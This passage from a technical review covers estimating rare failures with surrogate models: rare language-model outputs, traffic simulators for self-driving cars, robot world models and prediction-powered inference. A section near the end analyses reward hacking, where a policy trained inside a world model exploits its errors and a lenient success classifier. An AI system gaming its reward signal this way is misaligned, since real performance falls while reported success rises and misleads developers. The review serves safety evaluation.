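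Angell and colleagues acknowledge that some of those flags may be false. With 10,000 harmless answers per request, even a grader with a specificity of 99.99% would falsely flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The grader was StrongREJECT, whose flags were mostly wrong in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although Angell and colleagues set a stricter threshold and did not use attacks. But one of their other models, Olmo, had flagged answers for only 18% of requests, so the grader's specificity must have been well above 99.99% on most of Olmo's answers.

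They found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift p by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other versions of the same request. They then forecast the highest p among unseen prompts, with good results. But the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so almost every request had versions in both the set used to make the forecasts and the unseen set. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the forecasts would work for new kinds of request.

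### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simpler problem with a known answer. They estimate how often a small language model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next, given random inputs from a fixed distribution. They measured the true probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

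The paper compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations (its internal numbers) and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations.

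Importance sampling was more accurate overall than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling returns zero if its search finds no suitable input, much like active learning that never reaches a failure region. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate without finding such an input, but it assumes independence. If two parts are uncorrelated but still tend to be extreme together, the estimated tail is wrong.

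Wu and Hilton penalised an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − log(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that a developer would not have these probabilities, and proposes a score that stays finite at zero. It also adapts multilevel splitting, the idea behind subset simulation, to the model's internal numbers. This method was less biased than the independence method, which tends to overestimate very rare events. However, the independence method could score better when underestimates were penalised heavily. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic behaviour may therefore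 reasonably prefer the more biased method.

These experiments need no grader because a program can check a single token without error, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest defining it by another language model's answer to a fixed question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. The methods would then estimate how often that model answers yes. If a harm occurs once in a million answers and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfect estimate of how often the grader answers yes would be about 100 times the true rate of harm.

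## Learned traffic simulators: estimating how often a self-driving car crashes

The chance that a self-driving car kills someone in a given mile is also too small to measure by sampling, at least before the car is in wide use. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013 (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, *Driving to Safety*). By the 3/n rule, we would need 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same cars.

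Fleets have grown since then. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless cars in several US cities, reports a total of nearly 200 million miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles would include about 380 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 10%. But 200 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Those miles also accumulate after release, whereas a developer wants to know the risk of new software before putting it on the road.

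### How small errors become false crashes

A traffic simulator controls the other road users around the car being tested. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, which cannot react if the tested car behaves differently from the car in the recording. Others move vehicles by fixed rules. The standard driver models in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, never crash, so they cannot be used to estimate a crash rate.

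In a learned traffic simulator, a network trained on recorded driving predicts each road user's next movement from the recent movements of everyone nearby. The simulator moves the road users as predicted, gives the network their new positions and repeats this several times a second.

Each prediction becomes part of the next input, so errors build up. If a simulated car drifts slightly out of its lane, the network has to predict from a position that is rare in the recordings, where its predictions are less reliable. Other cars then react to the drifting one, which spreads the error.

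Even an error that does not build up over time can greatly change the simulated crash rate. Suppose that when two cars meet at a junction, the gap between them is normally distributed with an average of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, and that they crash if it falls below zero. They would then crash in 3.2 of every 100,000 meetings. A simulator whose standard deviation is 10% too large would produce 4.4 times as many crashes. If it is 10% too small, the simulator would produce only about a seventh as many, and a self-driving car tested in it would look much safer than it is.

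### NeuralNDE: matching the crashes at one roundabout

*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simulator called NeuralNDE and compares its crashes with real ones. The study used a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors tracked every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second.

The roundabout had an unusually high crash rate, which made the comparison possible. *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same work, reports 14 crashes in 116,000 kilometres of driving, recorded over about 75 days. That is around 100 times the average US rate of reported crashes. At that average rate, capturing 14 crashes would take more than 7 million miles of recorded driving.

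NeuralNDE advances the traffic in steps of 0.4 seconds:

1. The main network takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts a range of possible next positions for each. The simulator draws one at random.
2. If no two vehicles would overlap, they all move to those positions.
3. If two would overlap, a component called the conflict critic lets the crash happen with a certain probability, which depends on the type of crash.
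4. In the remaining cases, a second network, the safety mapping network, shifts the vehicles to nearby positions where they do not touch, and the simulation continues.

The safety mapping network learned its corrections from a simple physical rule, in which two vehicles about to collide push each other apart along the directions they are facing.

The main network needs this help because crashes are rare. At 25 kilometres per hour, a car moves 2.8 metres in one step, so the recorded crash rate is one crash in about 3 million vehicle-steps. A network that made a crash-causing error once in 100,000 steps would still produce crashes at about 30 times the recorded rate.

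When Yan tested the simulator without the safety mapping network, the crash rate was several orders of magnitude too high, but ordinary driving was as realistic as with the network. He measured realism by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For vehicle speeds, the distance between the simulated and real distributions was 0.037 without the network and 0.040 with it. A developer who checked only speeds, gaps and yielding would have no reason to prefer the version with the realistic crash rate.

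### What NeuralNDE fitted and what it predicted

Yan and colleagues set the conflict critic's probabilities using the real crash statistics. They began with the same probability for every type of crash, ran the simulator, and multiplied the probability by the ratio of the recorded crash rate to the simulated one. They repeated the last two steps until the rates were close. For example, if a probability of 1% gave 2.5 crashes per 10,000 kilometres and the recorded rate was 1.21, the next value would be 0.48%.

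They then multiplied each crash type's probability by the ratio of its real share to its simulated share. If side-on crashes made up 60% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones, their probability would fall from 0.48% to 0.32%.

The table compares real data with simulated traffic, using about 15,000 hours of simulation for crashes and 100 hours for near misses. Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it, so a short time indicates a near miss.

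| Quantity | Real data | Fitted or predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 14 recorded crashes | Fitted | 1.25 per 10,000 km, against 1.21 in reality |
| Types of crash | 520 crashes in police reports | Fitted | Hellinger distance 0.019 |
| Severity of injuries | The same 520 crashes | Predicted | 0.082 |
| Gaps under 10 metres | Recorded traffic | Predicted | 0.047 |
| Post-encroachment time | Recorded traffic | Predicted | 0.070 |

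The close match in crash rate shows that the calibration worked, but it is not independent evidence that the simulator is accurate. The 3% difference between the simulated and recorded rates also means little, because with 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the real rate runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 per 10,000 kilometres.

The predicted quantities are better evidence. Near misses are a demanding test because the safety mapping network turns would-be crashes into near misses, and unrealistic corrections could have distorted their distribution. Severity is a weaker test because none of the 520 crashes in the police reports was serious or fatal; 498 caused no injury and 22 caused minor injuries. By the 3/n rule, serious and fatal crashes could still make up as much as about 0.6% of all crashes. The data therefore cannot show whether NeuralNDE gets the frequency of fatal crashes right,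 which is also hard to measure by road testing.

All these comparisons involve human drivers at a single site. Yan and colleagues also simulated a small network with an intersection and a roundabout, but SUMO supplied the "real" traffic, so that test compared one simulator with another. They note that people may drive differently around a self-driving car and that NeuralNDE may need further work to account for this.

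The conflict critic also acts only 0.4 seconds before a crash. A self-driving car's chance of avoiding a crash depends on what happens in the seconds before that, such as whether the other driver shows signs of failing to yield. A simulator could produce the right number of crashes but give too much or too little warning of them. Yan and colleagues show three simulated crashes that closely resemble crashes recorded on video. The resemblance is encouraging, but three crashes are too few to measure how much warning drivers typically get.

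### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Estimating a crash rate would take many runs even in a perfect traffic simulator, because crashes would be as rare there as on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the number of runs by training the simulated traffic to create danger. Their method is a form of importance sampling. Most vehicles drive normally, but at selected moments one of them is far more likely than a human driver to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the tested car.

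Feng and colleagues then correct for this by weighting each crash, multiplying together the weights of successive moves. If the test makes one move 1,000 times as likely as in normal traffic and a second move 50 times as likely, a crash that requires both counts as 1/50,000 of a crash.

A network learns what probability to give the dangerous move at each moment, to minimise the variance of the weighted estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because nearly all the training data come from moments when nothing could go wrong. It made no progress in a related task, where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible. Feng and colleagues therefore discard those moments and train only on those where another driver's move could affect the chance of a crash. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. They prove that leaving out moments that have no effect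 on the outcome does not bias the training.

The network could also learn to avoid crashes that it estimated poorly. When its own outputs determined its training data, it could fail to make a dangerous move, so the data would never include the crash that would have followed. This made the estimated crash rate too low. Collecting the training data with a fixed rule that makes a dangerous move 1% of the time corrected the problem.

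The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Normal simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
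| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real Lincoln car running open-source driving software drove around a track and responded to simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues used simpler driver models in these tests because they expected the full ones to require around 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests did not measure how often it would fail to see another vehicle.

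For the two-lane highway, they checked the method against 234 million runs in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash, the speed difference at impact and three measures of near misses. However, at a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, the 234 million runs contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly check the overall rate but not the frequency of an unusual type of crash.

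Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they equal the result from normal simulated traffic. That traffic is itself a surrogate, built from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, each cut-in gets half the weight it should, and cut-ins contribute half as much as they should to the estimated crash rate.

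The estimate can also be too low if the network has not learned some dangerous move, as with missed failure regions in structural reliability. Such a move is about as rare in the test as in normal traffic, or rarer, so a crash that requires it would almost certainly not appear in 156 laps.

### Generated scenes and the missing frequencies

NeuralNDE and the simulator that Feng and colleagues used represent traffic as moving rectangles. Newer simulators also generate what the car's sensors would detect. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which produces matching camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes.

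Waymo's engineers can change the tested car's route in a simulated scene to find out what would have happened if it had driven on instead of yielding. They can also place other road users, alter the road layout and traffic lights, or set the weather with a written description. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street and a truck facing the wrong way. The company says such scenes prepare its software for rare events and create "a more rigorous safety benchmark".

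A benchmark of this kind can expose a fault before it causes a crash, even if the scenes don't occur at their real frequency. Estimating a crash rate requires those frequencies, because each kind of event contributes its frequency multiplied by the chance that the car crashes when it happens. If wrong-way trucks appear once per million miles and the car hits one in 100 of them, they add one crash per 100 million miles. The simulator can at best supply the one-in-100 chance of a crash. The frequency has to come from road data, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the estimate for these crashes. Feng and colleagues could weight their crashes because they knew how often each move occurred in their normal traffic, but a scene that an engineer requests in words has no such probability.

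The chance of a crash within a scene also needs checking. Waymo says that Genie 3's general knowledge lets the simulator cover situations Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo therefore has no recordings of those situations from its cars to compare with the generated sensor data. The announcement relies on example scenes and does not compare simulated rates of crashes or near misses with real ones.

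An older approach starts from real crashes. Yan and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from police reports and other sources, then simulated their driving software in the same situations. Researchers don't have to show that these scenes are plausible, since the crashes happened, but near misses are hard to reconstruct because they usually leave no police report or similar record.

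### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators have begun to set conditions for using simulation as safety evidence. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

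The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries that are party to the underlying agreement object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so.

The forum also considered a parallel text, called a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the proposal requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and to keep monitoring their vehicles after release. An amendment proposed on 10 June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and identify the limitations of every set of simulation tools. Draft guidance for the two texts covers how to assess a simulation's credibility.

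For NeuralNDE, such a document would have to state that the simulator covers human drivers at one roundabout, that its makers fitted the crash rate to 14 crashes, and that the police data contained no serious injuries. A regulator could then see that the simulator provides poor evidence about deaths. Documenting a model's limits is not enough by itself, though. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia knew that the foam was far outside Crater's tested range, but they had no agreed rule for how much to distrust the result.

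Regulators have not settled that rule for vehicles either. At a UN workshop on letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with simulation, Britain and the European Commission presented a proposal based on the new regulation, and the car industry presented its own. GlobalAutoRegs lists the open questions, including how to define levels of credibility and how large a safety margin to require when a simulation's results are uncertain.

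## Video world models in place of robot trials

Waymo's simulator uses a network to generate what a car's sensors would record. Robot developers use the same kind of network to test robots that handle objects, because trials on a real robot are slow. For every task and every new version of the software, someone has to set up the table, watch the robot try, put everything back and start again. Some trials are too dangerous to run, such as testing whether a robot would grab a block when a person's hand is next to it. Physics simulators avoid both problems, but engineers have to build every object in them, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate.

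A video world model learns from recordings. Given a robot's next movements and camera images of the scene, it predicts the images the cameras would record afterwards. These predictions are a surrogate for the ground truth, a trial on the real robot.

### How a test runs

1. The policy receives the camera images and an instruction, such as to put a banana in a bowl, and outputs the robot's next movements.
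2. The world model receives the images and those movements, and generates the next images.
3. The policy receives the generated images and outputs more movements. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends.
4. A person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The predicted success rate is the share of generated videos in which the policy succeeds. Each generated image becomes part of the next input, so small errors can grow, as they can in a traffic simulator. These errors also change what the policy does. If the world model puts a cup slightly too far to the left, the policy will reach to the left. When a vision-language model scores the videos, it acts as a second surrogate and can make its own mistakes.

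### Google DeepMind's test with Veo

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind tried this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings to generate four matching camera views from a starting image and a series of robot poses. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction for each version. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. The team checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, including later tests with altered scenes.

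The world model generally ranked the eight policies correctly by success rate, though the rates it predicted were too low. This hardly matters for picking the best policy, but a developer who wants to know how often the robot will fail has to correct for it by running some of the same trials on the real robot.

The team then tried scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth that changed the background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and a second version of Veo generated the other three camera views. They also rebuilt the scenes on real tables and tested five of the policies there. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least, the new background more, and the new object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, across only a few kinds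 of change. All the policies did badly with new objects, which made them harder to rank.

The videos also helped explain some failures. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

Choromanski and colleagues report several limits. Each episode lasted only 8 seconds, and generating a minute or more of consistent video from all four cameras remains unsolved. The world model had trouble simulating contact, especially when objects were small. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

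### What a reproduced hazard confirms

The team also used the world model to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard and kept only those where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. In one, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

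These trials confirmed the world model's warnings, but they do not show how many hazards it misses. To measure that, the team would have to test the real robot in scenes where the generated video looked safe and count how often the robot acted dangerously. Checking only the answers that a chatbot grader flags has the same limit.

Without such trials, seeing no harmful outcomes in the generated videos does not show that the policy is safe. The world model may have generated a harmless outcome for a harmful action, and a hazard that takes more than 8 seconds to develop would not appear.

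### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

There is evidence that world models turn failures into successes. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced a system that later became WorldGym. They trained a world model on recordings of several kinds of robot and on runs from LIBERO, a physics simulator. They then ran policies in both LIBERO and the world model, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each generated video showed a success.

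The world model underestimated success rates for actions from the policy that had produced its training data and overestimated them for unfamiliar actions, but it still ranked the policies correctly. Errors of this kind can narrow the predicted gap between good and bad policies without changing their order. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, predictions of 70% and 35% rank them correctly but make the worse one look much safer than it is.

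The Veo predictions were too low even in altered scenes. That result may seem to conflict with this finding only because the two studies tested different kinds of novelty, since a policy in an unfamiliar scene may still reach and grasp in familiar ways.

### Optimism bias

In *MIRABENCH*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often world models show success after actions that should fail. They start with a sequence of actions that succeeds, then alter it so that it should fail, keeping the first image the same. They define optimism bias as:

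optimism bias = P(the video shows success | the actions fail in reality)

A faithful world model has a bias of 0, while one that always shows success has a bias of 1. The six kinds of alteration make the robot grip too weakly, let go too early, let the object slip while carrying it, make unsteady contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot the object. For world models that accept only text, the researchers described the failing action in words.

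They tested 12 model configurations, and the bias ranged from 13% to 87%. Nine of the 12 showed success for more than half of the failing actions. The table gives six of the results:

| World model | Tasks completed with the original actions | Failing actions shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 51% |
| The same after further training | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 87% |
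| The same after further training | 92% | 87% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 64% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 13% |

A world model can do well on actions that should succeed and still predict failure poorly. Kling's videos showed success on every task with the original instructions, but also for nearly two-thirds of the instructions that should have led to failure. Larger models were not reliably better.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Eleven of the 12 scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model and a margin of error of 10 to 16 percentage points. Vision-language models did the scoring, and their scores matched human judgments on a little over 85% of held-out examples. The two columns are also hard to compare. The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks with the original actions, yet oddly it showed success for 87% of the failing actions.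 One possible reason is that the bias test measures whether the outcome changes between the original and altered actions, so a model that ignores the alteration could count as optimistic even if neither video shows a clear success.

Yang and colleagues think the main cause is that robot training data consist mostly of successes. Failures are scarce, as they are in structural engineering data, but the people who prepare robot data also often remove them. A world model trained on such data can learn what usually follows from the first image and give too little weight to the action.

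For example, suppose 95% of the training videos that start with a gripper above a cup end with the cup in the air. Before the model takes the action into account, the odds of success are 19 to 1. If a badly aimed movement lowers the odds by a factor of 5, to 3.8 to 1, the model still shows success 79% of the time.

The results for the smaller DreamDojo fit this explanation. Further training, mostly on successes, greatly improved its performance with the original actions but raised its bias from 51% to 77%. The larger version's bias stayed at 87%, so the evidence for the cause is only suggestive.

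### Failures of the wrong kind, in the wrong place

A world model can also show the wrong kind of failure. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with RoboTwin, a physics simulator that served as the ground truth for the results below. They ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each, and sorted the failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one.

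For each policy, the paper compared how often each type of failure occurred in the world model and in RoboTwin. The average error ranged from 15.9 percentage points for the best world model to 33.5 for the worst. Repeated runs of RoboTwin itself differed by only 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the error.

The world models also showed failures at the wrong stage of a task. One policy had to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would probably work on how the robot places blocks, when the main problem was grasping them.

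The last test concerned the failure boundary, where success turns into failure. Zhang and colleagues changed an object's position, angle or size in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They chose 60 such pairs, remeasured the success rates in RoboTwin with new random seeds, and ran each world model ten times per condition.

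Seven world models each predicted the change for 60 pairs, and 400 of the 420 predicted changes (95.2%) were smaller than the change in RoboTwin. In one task, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Four world models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

These results could mean that the world models are less sensitive to changes in the scene, or that their failure boundaries are in a different place. If a world model's boundary for the bottle were at −90 degrees, it would show no change between −60 and −80 but might show a steep fall in success a little further on. Because the researchers chose pairs where RoboTwin's success rate changed sharply, a shifted boundary would usually appear as too small a change. In either case, a developer would think the robot could handle a bottle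 at −80 degrees when it always fails there.

### Two world models with smaller errors

Newer results are more encouraging. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. They then ran eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting points in both PrimeSim and the LIBERO physics simulator. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its predicted success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by at most 7.

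On the same test, another world model, built by fine-tuning a general video generator, had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim also did better than five other world models on a test of whether objects stay still when the robot does not touch them, scoring 85.7 out of 100 against 77.5 for the runner-up.

These comparisons again used a physics simulator as the ground truth. Davies and colleagues say they have not yet shown that PrimeSim can replace trials on a physical robot. The test was also probably easier than WorldFailBench, whose five policies came from three model families.

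*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trains a world model to predict failures without collecting more real ones. It takes a recorded movement and shifts its end point, so that the gripper may miss the object. There is no recording of what the altered movement would do, but some errors are obvious from the world model's generated video alone, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. *DreamTrue* trains a reward model on people's labels of such errors and uses its scores to train the world model further.

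Three people then judged videos of 160 altered movements without knowing which model had produced each one. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% before this training to 6% after it. People made these judgments, so the result does not depend on the reward model that guided the training. Another world model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a rate of 7.5% on the same test, so this training may not be the only way to reduce such errors. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly alter the gripper's timing or position, then reward the world model for following the altered action and generating physically plausible motion.

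Li and colleagues also tested whether DreamTrue predicts success rates better than an existing world model, Ctrl-World. They used 240 runs of four policies in RoboTwin, of which 96 succeeded and 144 failed:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
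| Overall bias in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |

DreamTrue showed fewer than half as many false successes as the other world model. But the two models differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of training on altered actions. The test was also easier than a full loop, in which an error in one image can affect the policy's next action. Here, both models received the full sequence of movements the policy had already made in RoboTwin.

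### Why a correct ranking can hide a wrong boundary

A correlation across policies compares each policy's average success rate in the world model with its average in real trials, over many conditions. It is high when the world model gives better policies higher scores, even if every score is wrong. It also does not show which conditions cause the failures.

Suppose that an object can be anywhere from 0 to 10 cm from its usual place, with every distance equally likely. Each policy succeeds up to a certain distance and always fails beyond it. A world model puts each limit 2 cm too far out:

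| Policy | Real limit | Limit in the world model | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cm | 4 cm | 20% | 40% |
| B | 4 cm | 6 cm | 40% | 60% |
| C | 6 cm | 8 cm | 60% | 80% |
| D | 8 cm | 10 cm | 80% | 100% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, but every failure boundary is wrong. Policy D never fails in the world model, but it fails in one out of five real trials.

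A world model can match a policy's real success rate exactly and still predict failures under the wrong conditions. Suppose policy D fails in reality when the object is more than 8 cm away, but fails in the world model when the object is less than 2 cm away, and both success rates are 80%. A developer who used the world model to set a safe working range would choose the wrong one. The small average gap for PrimeSim therefore does not show that it predicts failures under the right conditions.

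WorldFailBench provides some evidence that a world model can track success rates better than other models do and still be worse at predicting how those rates change. The world model DW05 had the highest correlation with RoboTwin's success rates, at 0.60, while the next best had 0.26. But when an object's size changed, DW05 predicted the correct direction of change in success rate for only 29% of pairs, the lowest share among the seven models. Predictions of no change counted as wrong, so 29% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

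### From common failures to rare ones

Failures were common in all these tests. The best policy in the PrimeSim test failed 15% of the time, and 60% of runs in the DreamTrue comparison failed. A robot that works around people would need to injure them far less often than that. An average error of 2.8 percentage points is small next to a failure rate of 15%, but it is 28 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

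DreamTrue's low overall bias also depends on how common failures were, because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancelled out. If it had the same error rates on a policy that fails once in 1,000 trials, it would wrongly show failure in about 11.5% of the successful trials, so the predicted failure rate would be roughly 115 times the true one. It would also show 1 in 12 real failures as a success. A grader that looks for rare harmful answers has the same problem with false alarms.

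The error rates would probably change, because a policy this reliable would encounter different situations and make different mistakes. None of these studies measures how well a world model predicts failures that happen once in 1,000 trials. Even with a perfect world model, 300 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1%.

### Training a policy inside the world model

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a policy in a world model, rewarding it when the generated video shows success. As with training against a reward model, this can lead the policy to find actions that the world model wrongly shows succeeding and to take them often.

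Suppose a careful grasp succeeds 90% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. A careless grasp succeeds 10% of the time in reality but 95% of the time in the world model. If the policy uses the careless grasp in 1% of trials, the predicted success rate is less than 1 point too high. Training in the world model then favours the careless grasp because it earns slightly more reward there. If the policy comes to use it every time, the predicted success rate rises to 95% while the real one falls to 10%.

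The classifier that judges success is a second surrogate the policy can exploit. In PrimeSim's training setup, it checks every generated frame, and the episode counts as a success if any frame passes. If the classifier wrongly passed one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would mark 18% of failed 200-frame episodes as successes. A policy could raise its reward by producing images that the classifier wrongly passes.

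Davies and colleagues trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside PrimeSim, then tested it in LIBERO. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The two figures stayed within 2 points of each other, so most of the improvement carried over to LIBERO. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit PrimeSim's errors, PrimeSim's estimate would have risen much more than the success rate in LIBERO.

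This training run was deliberately short. A longer one with regular tests outside the world model could show whether the real success rate falls, as the gold reward did in the reward-model experiments. Those tests would eventually have to use a real robot, because a policy can do well in both PrimeSim and LIBERO by relying on an error they share.

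## Robot tests: combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer who can run only 60 trials on a real robot can use them to correct the results of many simulated ones. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it from survey statistics for scientists with many machine-learning predictions but few measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots in a version called SureSim.

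### The estimate and its correction

The developer draws test conditions at random from the conditions of use, such as objects and their starting positions, and simulates the robot in all of them. In a random few, the developer also runs the real robot. These are the paired trials. If f is the simulated score and Y the real one:

estimate = average of f over all simulated trials + average of (Y − f) over the paired trials

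Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 35 times in reality. The real success rate in these pairs is 20 percentage points lower, so the estimated real success rate is 90% − 20%, or 70%.

As in metamodel-based importance sampling, the estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is. On average, the first term equals the simulator's success rate, and the second equals the real rate minus the simulator's, so the simulator's rate cancels out. A simulator that always showed success would give 100% + (70% − 100%), which is also 70%.

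A poor simulator still affects the width of the interval around the estimate. With n paired trials and N further simulated ones, the usual 95% interval for large samples is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

With real trials alone, it is the average of Y ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y)/n). Simulated trials are cheap, so the developer can make N large enough for the second term to be negligible. The simulator then narrows the interval only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), which requires it to predict the results of individual trials. The table shows four simulators of a robot that really succeeds 70% of the time:

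| Simulator | Simulated success rate | Var(Y − f) | Real trials needed, compared with no simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every trial | 70% | 0 | Very few |
| Shows every success correctly, but also two-thirds of failures as successes | 90% | 0.16 | 76% |
| Always shows success | 100% | 0.21 | 100% |
| Shows success at random in 70% of trials | 70% | 0.42 | 200% |

Using the last simulator doubles the number of real trials needed, even though its success rate is exactly right. Using the second reduces it by about a quarter, even though that simulator overstates the success rate by 20 points.

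A developer can avoid the loss in the last row by giving the simulator's results less weight. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for self-driving cars and four-legged robots by multiplying f by a coefficient that depends on its correlation with Y. With the best coefficient and unlimited simulation, the share of real trials saved is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% and one of 0.9 saves 81%. The paper also trains a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation, but the training uses up some of the paired trials.

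### What the guarantee promises

The formula with 1.96 is an approximation that can fail with few trials, while SureSim's intervals are valid for any number. At 90% confidence, if a developer repeated the whole procedure many times with new random conditions, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the robot's true average score.

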